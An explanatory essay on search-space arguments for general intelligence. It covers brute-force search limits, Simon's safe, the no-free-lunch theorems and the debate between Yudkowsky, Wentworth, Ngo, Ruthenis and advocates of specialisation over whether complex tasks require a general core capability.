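# Search-space arguments for general learning: why complex tasks cannot be mastered by brute-force trial and error, and what this predicts about AI

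## Why brute-force search fails, and what makes large search spaces manageable

Search-space arguments for general learning concern what a system must be like to master very complex tasks. They start from the fact that a task such as designing a car has too many possible solutions for anyone to find a good one by trying them all. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) conclude that any system that masters such tasks must have a general core capability, meaning one shared set of learning and reasoning abilities that serves many unrelated tasks. The alternative is a collection of specialised systems, each built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks.

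The arithmetic is undisputed, but its implications depend on when a search can do better than trying every option. Computer scientists have studied that question since the 1950s.

### A small design problem

Suppose an engineer wants to design the lightest steel footbridge frame that can carry a certain load. The drawing has 20 places where a strut could go, and at each place the engineer either puts one in or leaves it out. Every combination of these choices is a candidate, however useless, and the set of all candidates is the search space. With two options at each of 20 places, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, candidates.

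The engineer also needs a way to score the candidates. A verifier is a test, simulator or proof checker that does this automatically, such as a program that calculates the forces in a frame and checks whether it holds. If the program takes one second per frame, it can score the whole space in 12 days. Without such a program, a workshop would have to build and load each frame, which would take almost 2,900 years at one frame a day. The trial budget is the number of candidates the engineer can try and score with the time, money and computing power available, so it depends on how much of each a trial uses.

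Brute-force search means trying candidates one after another, or at random, without using past results to choose the next. No engineer would design a bridge this way, because testing one frame gives information about others. For example, a frame that holds will usually still hold with one more strut in it. Any regularity of this sort is called structure. Another example is that a triangle of struts keeps its shape under load while a square folds, which suggests building from triangles. This rule of thumb is a heuristic, which directs the search towards promising candidates but does not guarantee success. The engineer knew about triangles before the first trial on this bridge, from a textbook or from other bridges. Knowledge that a system brings to a task in this way is called prior knowledge. When a rule learned on old bridges also works on a new one, the rule shows generalisation, which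 means good performance on cases outside the training experience.

### How fast the number of candidates grows

If a design involves n choices with k options each, there are k^n possible designs. The search space therefore grows exponentially with the number of choices, and each additional yes/no choice doubles it.

| Yes/no choices | Candidates | Time at one trial a second | Time at 10^18 trials a second |
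|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 12 days | under a trillionth of a minute |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 35,000 years | about a millionth of a second |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^16 years | 14 days |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^22 years | 40,000 years |
| 118 | 3.3 × 10^35 | 10^28 years | 10.5 billion years |

The rate in the last column is an overestimate, because the largest supercomputers perform roughly 10^18 arithmetic operations a second and scoring even one small frame takes many operations. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or 4.4 × 10^17 seconds, so a machine running at the column's rate for that whole time would have made about 4 × 10^35 trials. That is enough to try every combination of about 118 independent yes/no choices.

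Faster hardware barely raises the limit, because a machine a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more choices in the same time. A car involves far more than 128 choices, many of them with dozens of options.

### Simon's safe

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave a well-known example of how a large search can be made manageable. A safe's lock has ten dials with 100 settings each, which makes 100^10, or 10^20, combinations. A burglar who tries them blindly will, on average, go through about half of them, or 5 × 10^19, before the safe opens. At one per second, this would take more than a hundred times the age of the universe.

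Now suppose the lock is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting. The burglar can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 tries for each. The 500 tries take a little over eight minutes.

Both locks have the same number of combinations, but the burglar learns more from each trial on the defective one. A failed trial on the sound lock rules out one combination, while a click on the defective lock rules out 99% of those remaining. Adding an eleventh dial multiplies the work by 100 on the sound lock but adds only 50 tries on the defective one.

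Simon warned in a footnote that the safe may exaggerate the saving, because it treats all arrangements as equally probable. He claimed that human problem solving, from the clumsiest to the most brilliant, consists of trial and error combined with selectivity. He traced the selectivity to the results of earlier trials on the same problem, such as the click, and to experience with similar problems. A searcher can rely mostly on feedback when trials are cheap, but will run out of budget early if each trial requires a prototype and feedback is the only guide.

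### Four ways of cutting a space down

Hill climbing is the simplest way to use feedback. The engineer starts from some frame, scores the 20 frames that differ from it by one strut, moves to the best of them and repeats. Ten such moves take about 200 trials, in a space of a million frames. The search stops at a frame that no single change improves. This may be only a local optimum, meaning that a very different frame could be far better but every path to it leads through worse ones. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) describes a common remedy, which is to climb again from a random new starting point. Hill climbing, to which biologists often compare evolution, needs a space in which neighbouring candidates have related scores. The clicking safe is an ideal case, because each dial set correctly raises the score and the search cannot get stuck before reaching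 the full combination. With the silent safe, every wrong combination scores the same, so hill climbing has no feedback to use.

A second method is to split the problem into subproblems. If the 20 strut choices fell into two groups of ten that did not affect each other, the engineer could solve each group separately, with 2 × 1,024 trials instead of a million. Simon illustrated this with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. When the telephone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then groups of ten groups, so an interruption destroys only the group he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus completes 44 of every million watches he starts, and Simon calculated that he needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. Simon thought this estimate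 of the advantage was conservative, because neither watchmaker has to search for the right order in which to assemble the parts.

But splitting a problem works only if its parts interact weakly. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside each part. His example was a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and poorly insulated partitions inside each room. Temperatures even out within a room in hours, but across the building only after days. Once each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the temperatures in the whole building. Very few conceivable systems have this property, as Simon noted, but it is common in nature and society. An engineer can design the footbridge's railing and frame more or less separately, but can't do the same with the struts of the frame, because removing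 one changes the forces in many of the others.

Heuristics can come from experience, but there is also a systematic way to produce them. Drop some of the constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use its solution as a guide to the original. The standard example is finding the shortest way through a maze with A* (pronounced "A star"), an algorithm that Hart and colleagues developed in 1968, according to the textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, in its *References and Further Reading*. On a maze drawn on a square grid, it works as follows:

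- For each square it has reached, the algorithm records the number of steps taken from the entrance.
- It adds an estimate of the steps still to go. To get the estimate it ignores the walls and counts the squares across and up to the exit.
- It continues from the square with the lowest sum, updates the neighbouring squares, and repeats until the exit itself has the lowest sum.

Removing walls never makes the shortest route longer, so the estimate is never too high, and A* is guaranteed to find a shortest route. The search can still be slow. If a long dead end points straight at the exit, A* will explore much of it first.

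The algorithm also avoids checking every route. A street grid of 20 by 20 blocks has only 441 crossings, but about 138 billion routes that run between opposite corners without turning back. A shortest route through a crossing must contain a shortest route to that crossing, so the algorithm needs to keep only one shortest route to each crossing.

The estimate that ignores walls works for any entrance and exit. It depends more on the surroundings than on the particular goal, so a searcher can reuse it when the goal changes. Engineers similarly drop constraints. They may first calculate only whether a frame carries its static load, leaving out wind and metal fatigue. A frame that fails this check will also fail the full test, so there is no reason to build it.

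The fourth method is to learn a model of the scores. A program fits a neural network, or some simpler formula, to a few hundred frames that the engineer has tested, and predicts the scores of the others. Each prediction takes little computation, so the program can rank all million frames. The engineer then tests the frames with the best predictions, adds the results to the data and fits the model again. The model can also be fitted to data from other bridges, which gives it prior knowledge to apply to the new one. Its predictions are accurate only to the extent that the untested frames resemble the tested ones, and choosing the frames with the highest predictions tends to select some whose scores the model has overestimated.

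### The no-free-lunch theorem

All four methods depend on structure. Wolpert and Macready turned this dependence into a theorem. Let X be a finite set of candidates and Y a finite set of scores. A problem is a function f that assigns a score to each candidate, so the number of possible problems is |Y| raised to the power |X|. A search algorithm takes the candidates tried so far, with their scores, and selects one that it has not yet tried. Let d be a sequence of scores that an algorithm might obtain in m trials. Then for any two algorithms a and b, and any d,

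Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b)

where the sum runs over all possible problems f. Across all problems, then, both algorithms produce any given sequence of scores equally often. It follows that every measure of success which depends only on the scores has the same average for both. If algorithm a beats b on some set of problems, b must beat a on the rest. Random search is among the algorithms covered, and so is an absurd one that always moves to the worst neighbour: averaged over all problems, it finds high scores as fast as hill climbing does.

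Igel's review *No Free Lunch Theorems* lists all 16 problems in which four candidates each score 0 or 1. Suppose a searcher has two trials to find a 1. Whichever candidate it tries first scores 0 in eight of the 16 problems, and whichever it tries second scores 0 in four of those eight. Every algorithm therefore succeeds in exactly 12 of the 16 problems. No choice of the second candidate can improve on this, because the first score gives no information about the other three.

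The theorem counts only distinct trials and ignores the computing time an algorithm needs to choose the next candidate. Most importantly, it gives every possible problem equal weight. Later researchers, whose work Igel reviews, found that it also holds for a narrower class of equally likely problems exactly when the class is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any problem's scores among the candidates produces another problem in the class. The silent safe meets this condition because only one combination opens it, that combination could be any of them, and shuffling produces another safe of the same kind. No method can open it in fewer than 5 × 10^19 trials on average. The clicking safe does not meet the condition, because shuffling would destroy the link between the number of clicks and the number of correct dials.

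Few classes meet the condition. With four candidates and two possible scores, Igel's formula gives 31 out of 65,535 classes, and the share shrinks extremely fast as the space grows. Igel argues that practical problems almost never meet the condition, because they nearly always have some notion of neighbouring candidates and some limit on how abruptly scores change between neighbours, and shuffling the scores breaks any such limit.

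Wolpert and Macready granted that no practitioner faces a uniform mix of all problems, but insisted that the existence of structure does not justify any particular algorithm unless someone knows what the structure is and builds it into the search. Igel adds a related result by Droste, Jansen and Wegener. For any problem on which an algorithm does well, there are enormously many others that differ from it on a small share of the candidates, and on which the same algorithm almost certainly fails within any practical number of trials.

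### The reply from compressible data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reject the conclusion, often drawn from the theorem, that each kind of problem needs its own method. They discuss a related theorem about supervised learning, in which a program sees labelled examples and must label new ones. Under that theorem, every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right when averaged over all possible ways of assigning two labels.

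They reply that real data look nothing like a uniform sample of all possible data. They measure the difference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Fewer than one in 500,000 of all possible bit strings can be shortened by even 20 bits, but real datasets compress well. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tables on various subjects. For most of these datasets, the compressed labels were far shorter than a plain listing, even after counting the size of the network.

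They then showed that neural networks favour simple patterns too. They turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks into small images with one pixel per column, then used these images to train networks designed for photographs. The networks predicted well even though the images had no spatial pattern to exploit, and a mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of the learned solution explained most of their accuracy. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences as the formulas behind them became more complex. Even untrained models with random settings produced simple sequences more often than would be expected by chance.

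Goldblum and colleagues disagree with Wolpert and Macready less than it first appears. Wolpert and Macready demanded that somebody specify the structure, and Goldblum and colleagues propose that real problems tend to be simple in a measurable sense. One learner that prefers simplicity can then serve many fields. No theorem could establish this claim, because it is about the world we live in, but the evidence for it is good for prediction from labelled data. The experiments do not cover choosing which prototype to build next, and a preference for simple patterns is much less informative than knowing that triangles are rigid. The reply removes an objection to general learners, but showing that hard design problems require one would take a separate argument.

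### Size and difficulty

The number of trials brute-force search needs depends on both the size of the space and the number of good candidates in it. If n of the |X| candidates are acceptable, blind search without repeats needs (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) trials on average, a formula that Igel gives. For the 1,048,576 frames, that is about 524,000 trials if only one frame is acceptable and about 1,050 if 1,000 are. Even in a space of 10^100 candidates, blind search takes only about a thousand trials on average if one candidate in a thousand is acceptable.

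A vast space can be easy to search even when it contains only one solution. A Sudoku with 51 empty squares has 9^51 ways of filling them in, about 5 × 10^48, which is ten trillion times what the imaginary machine could try in the age of the universe. People routinely solve such puzzles by hand, because each digit they write rules out others. Sudoku is also a standard example of a problem whose solutions are easy to check. Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP, and the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently P. Whether the two classes are the same is an open question, so the fact that a problem's solutions are easy to check does not prove that they can be found easily.

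Opinions about how hard particular problems are have changed. One way to check whether a 300-digit number is prime is to try every possible divisor up to its square root, about 10^150 of them. In 2002 three computer scientists at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur published an efficient method that always gives the right answer, as MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of a broader assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the time needed to solve a basic type of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of yes/no variables. Researchers had long assumed it was true and used it to argue that many other searches could not be made much faster.

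Some large search spaces have no shortcut, and the size of the space does not show whether one exists. A 20 by 20 table of numbers has a determinant and a permanent. Both are sums over the same 2.4 × 10^18 ways of picking one number from every row and column, but in the determinant half of the terms carry a minus sign. The minus signs make it possible to simplify the table step by step without changing the result, so a computer can obtain the determinant in a few thousand operations. Nobody had found a comparable method for the permanent. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The proofs establish that no efficient general method for the permanent exists among those that use only arithmetic operations.

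## The argument from large search spaces to general intelligence

Engineers design cars all the time, although they could never find a working one by brute force. The argument from large search spaces tries to work out what those engineers must have, and what an AI system would need to do the same. It has four steps:

1. Brute-force search fails, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of choices.
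2. A successful solver must therefore exploit structure, so that the candidates it has tried tell it something about the others.
3. For tasks such as engineering design, trials on the task itself are too few or too costly to reveal that structure, so the knowledge must come from other tasks.
4. What carries knowledge between tasks is a general core capability, not a collection of specialised ones.

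The steps come from different people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, counted the possible arrangements of a car's atoms and later used the human brain as evidence for a general capability. John Wentworth works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He argued that human engineers could not have succeeded by brute force, and that AI training favours general methods because of how it works. The AI researcher Richard Ngo reached a conclusion close to step 3 without counting candidates.

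### The Corolla and the size of the target

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses a Toyota Corolla as the example. It has very roughly 10^29 atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange them make a car. If someone tried one random arrangement per Planck interval (about 5 × 10^-44 seconds), many ages of the universe would pass before a wheeled wagon turned up, let alone an engine. At that rate, one age of the universe is enough to try every combination of about 202 yes/no choices.

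Yudkowsky used the car to explain a way of measuring optimisation. Let p be the fraction of all possible outcomes that the designer would rank at least as high as the one achieved. This is also the probability that a random pick would do at least as well. The optimisation power in bits is log2(1/p), so each extra bit halves p.

Suppose the engineer settles on the eighth best of the footbridge's 1,048,576 possible frames. Eight frames, including this one, are at least as good, so p is 8/1,048,576, or one in 131,072. That is 17 bits of optimisation. Finding the best frame would take 20 bits, because p would be about one in a million.

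The number of bits depends only on the result. A burglar who opens one of Simon's safes has hit a target of one in 10^20, about 66 bits, however many tries it took. A commenter on the essay pointed out that exhaustive search is usually the best algorithm if resources don't count. Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used, and described intelligence as efficient optimisation. If hill climbing reaches the eighth-best frame in 200 trials, it achieves 0.085 bits per trial. Scoring every frame finds the best one, but achieves only 0.00002 bits per trial.

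The number of bits also depends on which space one counts. Yudkowsky noted that the parts of the Corolla's air conditioner could go together in thousands of ways, almost none of which would cool the car. A mechanic who picks the only working arrangement out of 4,096 achieves 12 bits of optimisation. The count is vastly higher if it covers arrangements of atoms, but the people who designed the parts did most of that work. Another commenter expected to be able to build some sort of motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but perhaps only a wooden bicycle on a desert island. Yudkowsky agreed that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, and said this was one reason he wrote of optimisation processes instead of optimisers.

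Audiences often asked Yudkowsky whether this was the creationists' argument that atoms shaken in a box would never form a rabbit. He replied that creationists leave out natural selection, which keeps useful mutations and so accumulates complexity over billions of years. For the same reason, the size of the Corolla's search space rules out blind search but not hill climbing through many generations of vehicles, by builders who know only how the previous ones performed.

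Steps 1 and 2 are therefore close to arithmetic, provided that good candidates are rare, as they clearly are for cars. As Yudkowsky put it, nobody can build even a wooden wagon by sawing boards into random shapes and nailing them together according to coin flips. But it takes very little to satisfy step 2, because any useful feedback counts as structure, including the clicks of a defective safe, which a burglar can hear without general intelligence.

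### What human engineering shows

Wentworth applied the count to people. He argued that in a high-dimensional world, where a great many things can vary independently, brute force is exponentially intractable, so no feasible number of humans could have succeeded by it. A rough calculation supports him. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had tried one design a second for 80 years, they would have made about 2.5 × 10^20 trials, enough to test every combination of only 67 yes/no choices. Successful inventors must therefore have had some way of narrowing the search, rather than being the lucky few among many people guessing at random.

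Yudkowsky drew a stronger conclusion from the brain. In a written debate with Ngo in September 2021, he recalled an argument he had once put to the economist Robin Hanson. Humans have a visual cortex, which processes what the eyes see, and a cerebellar cortex, which helps to coordinate movement. They have no "Car Design Cortex", but they design cars anyway. Evolution had a very long time to shape the first two regions, but it can't have shaped one for designing cars, because there were no cars. Whatever people use to design cars must have developed for something else.

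Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made much the same point in December 2025, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A page on its website, *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, compares people with animals. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface. The falcon would drown in the sea and the whale cannot fly, but humans have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in machines they designed. Humans' distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so evolution can't have put the knowledge of how to build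 skyscrapers and moon rockets into human genes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mind's generality should be judged by how much it learns rather than how much it knows.

This is good evidence that a mind does not need an inborn faculty for each thing it does, but it is less clear that it shows a single shared ability. A car designer uses sight, spatial imagination, language, arithmetic and planning, and several older abilities might combine to do the work without a general one. Engineers also train for years, and a person born without a brain region for car design can still acquire a very specialised skill through practice.

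### When trials are scarce

Step 3 depends on how many trials the designer can run. Suppose, as a great simplification, that designing a car involves 10,000 yes/no choices. A hill climber that scores every single change to one design needs 10,000 trials for each move. At one prototype a week, this takes 192 years, so the designer needs to know in advance which changes are worth testing. With a simulator that scores a design every second, it takes less than three hours, and the designer can learn much about the space from the trials alone.

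But the simulator contains knowledge from elsewhere. A program that predicts how a car crumples in a crash relies on laws of mechanics that people worked out on other problems. Step 3 holds here, because knowledge has moved from one task to another. That knowledge is in the simulator, however, so the program that searches for a better bumper can be completely specialised.

The argument also depends on where one task ends and the next begins. Carmakers have more than a century of earlier cars to learn from. If every new model is a separate task, then knowledge does come from other tasks, but mostly from very similar ones, and a system specialised in cars could carry it over. If all car design is one task, carmakers have already had a great many trials at it. The argument supports a general capability only if designing a car requires knowledge from tasks quite unlike car design. Engineers do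 use such knowledge, including thermodynamics and the chemistry of metals, but how much a new car depends on it is an empirical question that the size of the search space cannot settle.

In 2020, Ngo argued from the scarcity of training data rather than the size of the search space. He contrasted two ways of building capable AI. In the task-based approach, developers train a system directly on each task they want it to do. In the generalisation-based approach, they train it on a broad range of other tasks, and it then does new ones with little or no training on them. His example of a job that calls for the second approach was chief executive. A chief executive's decisions can take years to play out, and no one can run the same company a thousand times to see which work best. There is too little data to train on the job itself, so a system that does it well would have to use abilities it learned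 from other tasks.

Ngo's argument supports step 3 better than the size of the search space does. A chief executive who must accept or reject a merger has a search space of only two options, but brute force is useless because the company can try only one. A task with an astronomical number of candidate solutions, on the other hand, may need no outside knowledge if trials are easy to run and informative. Ngo's argument does not apply where developers can collect or generate plenty of data for the task.

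### Why training might produce a general method

The step from borrowed knowledge to a general core needs a separate premise. Wentworth offered one in 2022, arguing that training an AI system on varied problems tends to produce general-purpose search, a process that takes any goal from a wide class and returns a plan for achieving it.

Such a process can start with the tightest constraint instead of generating whole plans and discarding the bad ones. In Wentworth's example of a grocery trip, someone with a busy week first looks for a free slot in the calendar, because time is the tightest constraint, and then picks whichever shop is nearest at that hour. They can work out the exact route and the space in the car later. Looking for a free slot first is also a good way to plan a meeting, a workout or a holiday. Wentworth observed that heuristics tend to carry over to new goals in the same environment,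 as the maze estimate does. Search also tends to break a problem into smaller search problems, which is another reason to have one method that accepts any goal.

He then argued that training favours compact solutions. A neural network has many adjustable values, called parameters, and training looks for settings that perform well. Suppose a network has 1,000 on/off parameters. A solution that needs particular values for 100 of them leaves 900 free, so 2^900 settings implement it. If a solution fixes 300, only 2^700 settings implement it. If both perform equally well, a random search through the settings is 2^200 times as likely to hit the compact one. Real training does not pick settings at random, but Wentworth expected it to favour compact solutions too. If the problems vary enough, a few general pieces fix fewer parameters than a separate method for each problem.

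Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the same difference with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, such as the one from her house to the hardware store. Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere, avoid traffic and perhaps even design the streets of another town. A grid of 20 by 20 blocks has 840 stretches of street between neighbouring crossings, but 194,040 possible trips from one crossing to another. Someone who has to make all those trips would do far better to learn the streets and how to combine them than to memorise each route.

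If Alice makes only three trips, however, memorising is less work. Wentworth's argument likewise requires training varied enough to make general methods worthwhile, and a network able to express them. Goldblum and colleagues' experiments support the premise that neural networks tend towards simple solutions, but a tendency towards simple number sequences is very different from a planner that accepts any goal. There is also pressure towards memorising, because general search uses computation each time, whereas a memorised answer is quick, and a large network has room for many such answers. Wentworth gave a reason to expect some general machinery, but it does not follow that this machinery accounts for most of what the network can do, or that it works far beyond the kinds of problems in the training.

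### Other ways to carry the knowledge

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) defined intelligence as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what seems beforehand to be an immense search space. Yudkowsky quoted this definition in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a follow-up to his 2008 essays. Lenat and Feigenbaum started from nearly the same premise as the argument for general intelligence, but concluded that this power comes mainly from specific knowledge of the field.

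Their evidence was Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and others had built to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For the formula C20H43N, the number of candidate structures fell as the program received more knowledge. The last column gives each reduction in bits.

| Knowledge added | Candidates left | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | (starting point) |
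| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 | 1.5 |
| Heuristics for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 | 3.5 |
| Chemistry from first principles | 1,074,648 | 0.3 |
| Rules for reading magnetic resonance data | 1 | 20.0 |

Of the 25 bits, 20 came from rules of thumb for one kind of measurement, and about a quarter of a bit came from first principles. These figures are for a single molecule and would change if the knowledge were added in a different order, but this is still a striking case of narrow expertise reducing 43 million possibilities to one. Lenat and Feigenbaum held that only a small part of such knowledge can apply across fields without losing most of its power. They also thought intelligent behaviour required no sophisticated, undiscovered reasoning method.

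Lenat and Feigenbaum did not think narrow expertise was enough, however. Programs that relied on it failed badly as soon as a problem fell outside their rules. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore proposed that a solver in an unfamiliar situation must fall back on more general knowledge, or on analogies from distant fields. An engineer with a strange faulty circuit might think of how water leaks from pipes, or of the last few times the car broke down. They admitted that they had less evidence for this proposal than for the value of specific knowledge. If they were right, step 3 is correct that knowledge has to come from other tasks, but most of it can be kept in a very large store and used with quite ordinary methods of reasoning.

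The generality could also come from many narrow abilities working together. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, a self-described exploratory essay, distinguishes two hypotheses. Under the compact hypothesis, some efficient methods work across most real-world problems and are not made up of narrower methods. Under the ensemble hypothesis, general ability comes from joining many narrow methods. The difference matters for forecasting because improvement in one field readily spreads to others under the compact hypothesis, while under the ensemble hypothesis a system largely has to learn each field separately.

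The essay presents face recognition as evidence that the human brain is an ensemble. Damage to one region can leave adults unable to tell faces apart although they still recognise objects, and a very rare condition has the reverse effect. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human ones. However, the visual cortex of people born blind takes on other work, such as reading braille, which suggests that brain tissue can learn many things. Neither finding is much evidence about engineering, because evolution had time to specialise the brain for an old skill like recognising faces but not for a new one like designing cars.

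The distinction between a general core capability and an ensemble of narrow methods is also blurry, because the essay allows for an ensemble that creates new narrow methods as it encounters new problems. The part that creates them would serve many unrelated tasks, which comes close to the definition of a general core capability. The disagreement is then about how much this part contributes compared with the narrow methods it produces.

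Much of the knowledge may also come from culture. No single person could design a Corolla from scratch, and engineers rely on textbooks, standards, suppliers and earlier cars. Other animals also remember, plan and experiment. Perhaps humans surpassed them mainly because language let each generation pass on what it had learned, so knowledge accumulated.

Thane Ruthenis doubts that culture can be a separate explanation. Ruthenis's *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) describes general intelligence as, among other things, a generator of heuristics that arrives at good guidelines for a new environment without much trial and error. In a discussion of the essay, Ruthenis gave the example of someone who has forgotten noughts and crosses and hears the rules again. Within an hour of thinking, and without playing a game, that person will see that the centre is a good square to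 take. Ruthenis argued that learning from other people's descriptions requires this sort of ability, so language and culture would be of little use without it.

The reply shows that humans must have some ability to use new concepts, but not that this ability differs in kind from that of other animals, or that it contributes more than accumulated knowledge does. Humans have both culture and an unusual ability to learn, so comparing them with animals that have much less of both cannot show how much each contributes.

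### The dispute over specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue directly against the idea of a general core in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. One of their co-authors is Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer whose remark that general intelligence does not exist had provoked Hassabis. They argue that humans are specialists who fail to notice what they cannot do. Their favourite example is chess, where Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write.

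Hassabis answered that being general does not mean being the best at everything. He accepted that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree, but said that in theory the brain's architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They have the stronger case, at least as far as search spaces are concerned. Brute force would also find the best car given enough time, so the search-space argument only works if trials are limited. It therefore can't be used to establish an ability that needs unlimited trials.

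Goldfeder and colleagues are less convincing when they use the no-free-lunch theorem to recommend specialists. The theorem averages over all possible problems, so we cannot infer from it whether protein folding and laundry have enough in common to share a method. Their argument from limited resources is stronger. A system that divides its capacity among many tasks has less for each, and training on one task can worsen performance on another if the two need different changes to the same parameters. They grant that learning tasks together helps when the tasks share structure, but they expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to perform worse than specialists at each, unless it develops specialised parts internally.

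That exception is a large concession. Some large AI models send each query to a subset of their parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as specialisation, but it could equally be called one general system with specialised parts. They also say that a system able to specialise in many things must first learn generic knowledge, and they want to judge AI by how fast it learns new skills. So both sides expect something to be shared across tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that the best performer on a given task will be a generalist, but a general learner could still produce the specialists, and step 4 depends more on the learner than on the form of what it produces.

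### What people predict from the argument

People draw three main forecasts from the argument:

- Specialised systems will stall on complex tasks, and more general ones will overtake them.
- Abilities will arrive together, because a system that masters one hard task will have most of what it needs for others.
- There is a threshold of generality, and systems below it are fundamentally less capable than those above it.

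The forecast that specialised systems will stall follows only where step 3 holds. If a task's results can be checked accurately, quickly and with little computation, a specialised system can keep learning from its own trials, and the argument gives no point at which it should stop improving. Even for tasks with few trials, the forecast also depends on step 4. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson expected AI to need separate training in many fields. Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute that the direct path to an intelligence explosion does not rely on general AI agents.

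To support the claim that abilities arrive together, Yudkowsky argued in the 2021 debate that nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. He thought many abilities that look separate are related in this way. People prove theorems using reasoning that their ancestors used to chip handaxes and deal with one another, so a system that learned to prove theorems might be closer to those other skills than it appears.

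The comparison is persuasive for cars of different colours, but it assumes that theorem proving and toolmaking also have a lot in common, and how much they share is the point in dispute. Ngo thought an AI could become far better than humans at proving theorems without having any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky himself allowed that a "shallow mind" might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, by combining a vast memory of simple proof patterns with a very deep search. He was not sure this would work, but it was consistent with his view of intelligence. Step 3 is weakest for tasks like this, because a computer can check the proof automatically.

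Yudkowsky and Ngo both saw some support for shared abilities in GPT-3. Yudkowsky said that it had generalised across fields more, and with a simpler design, than even he had argued to Hanson it should. Ngo agreed that this favoured Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's, but noted that GPT-3 could do various reasoning tasks while hardly acting as an agent with goals. Some abilities may therefore arrive together and others separately. Finding out which ones arrive together requires measuring actual models, because counting the candidates in a search space can't show this.

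Ruthenis makes the plainest version of the threshold claim, arguing that a system either has general intelligence or does not, with nothing in between. The main analogy is with Turing-completeness, a computing system's ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A system that falls just short of Turing-completeness can't do this, however large it is. Ruthenis believes that human thought has a similar universality, because people can form concepts for anything from particle physics to markets and then plan with them. On this view, systems without this universality could not do transformative work, such as automating research.

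But the threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low, as a commenter on Ruthenis's essay pointed out. Very simple systems pass it, and computers did so decades ago. If general intelligence is similar, the jump should come early, followed by a long period of improvement through better knowledge and more computing power. Ruthenis replied that Turing-completeness is only a precondition, and that a system also needs a planning method able to use any new concept it forms. That may be true, but then the analogy with Turing-completeness no longer shows that the planning method itself is all or nothing.

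Yudkowsky and Soares make the weaker claim that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the chess computer of the 1990s, could not play checkers, while a variant of the method behind the Go program AlphaGo also excelled at chess and Atari video games. They say that they cannot define generality precisely and that no mature formal theory of it exists. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, another page on their book's website, they say that threshold effects are their best guess about machine intelligence, but only a guess, and that their case for the danger of AI does not depend on it.

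A threshold could also be hard to see. Ruthenis told a language model that the made-up word "vulpnftj" was a variable worth −1 and asked for 3 plus that variable, and the model answered 2. Ruthenis thinks it only put new values into a pattern it already knew, and that language models have so many patterns, at so many levels of abstraction, that this is hard to tell apart from general intelligence. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that four scholars there disagreed in 2026, arguing that language models already are general intelligence by reasonable standards.

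If experts can look at the same systems and disagree about whether they have crossed the threshold, knowing that it exists does little to help predict when a particular ability will appear. But Ruthenis also claimed that no system below the threshold can automate research, and that scaling up language models will not take them across it. If scaled-up language models automate research, at least one of these claims is wrong.

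## Biological evolution: what trial and error achieved without foresight

Evolution produced eyes, wings and brains without any intelligence. Random mutations make offspring differ slightly from their parents, and those that survive and breed pass on their genes. If a process this simple can produce an eye, it's not obvious why a system would need a general core capability to design a car.

### The storm in the junkyard

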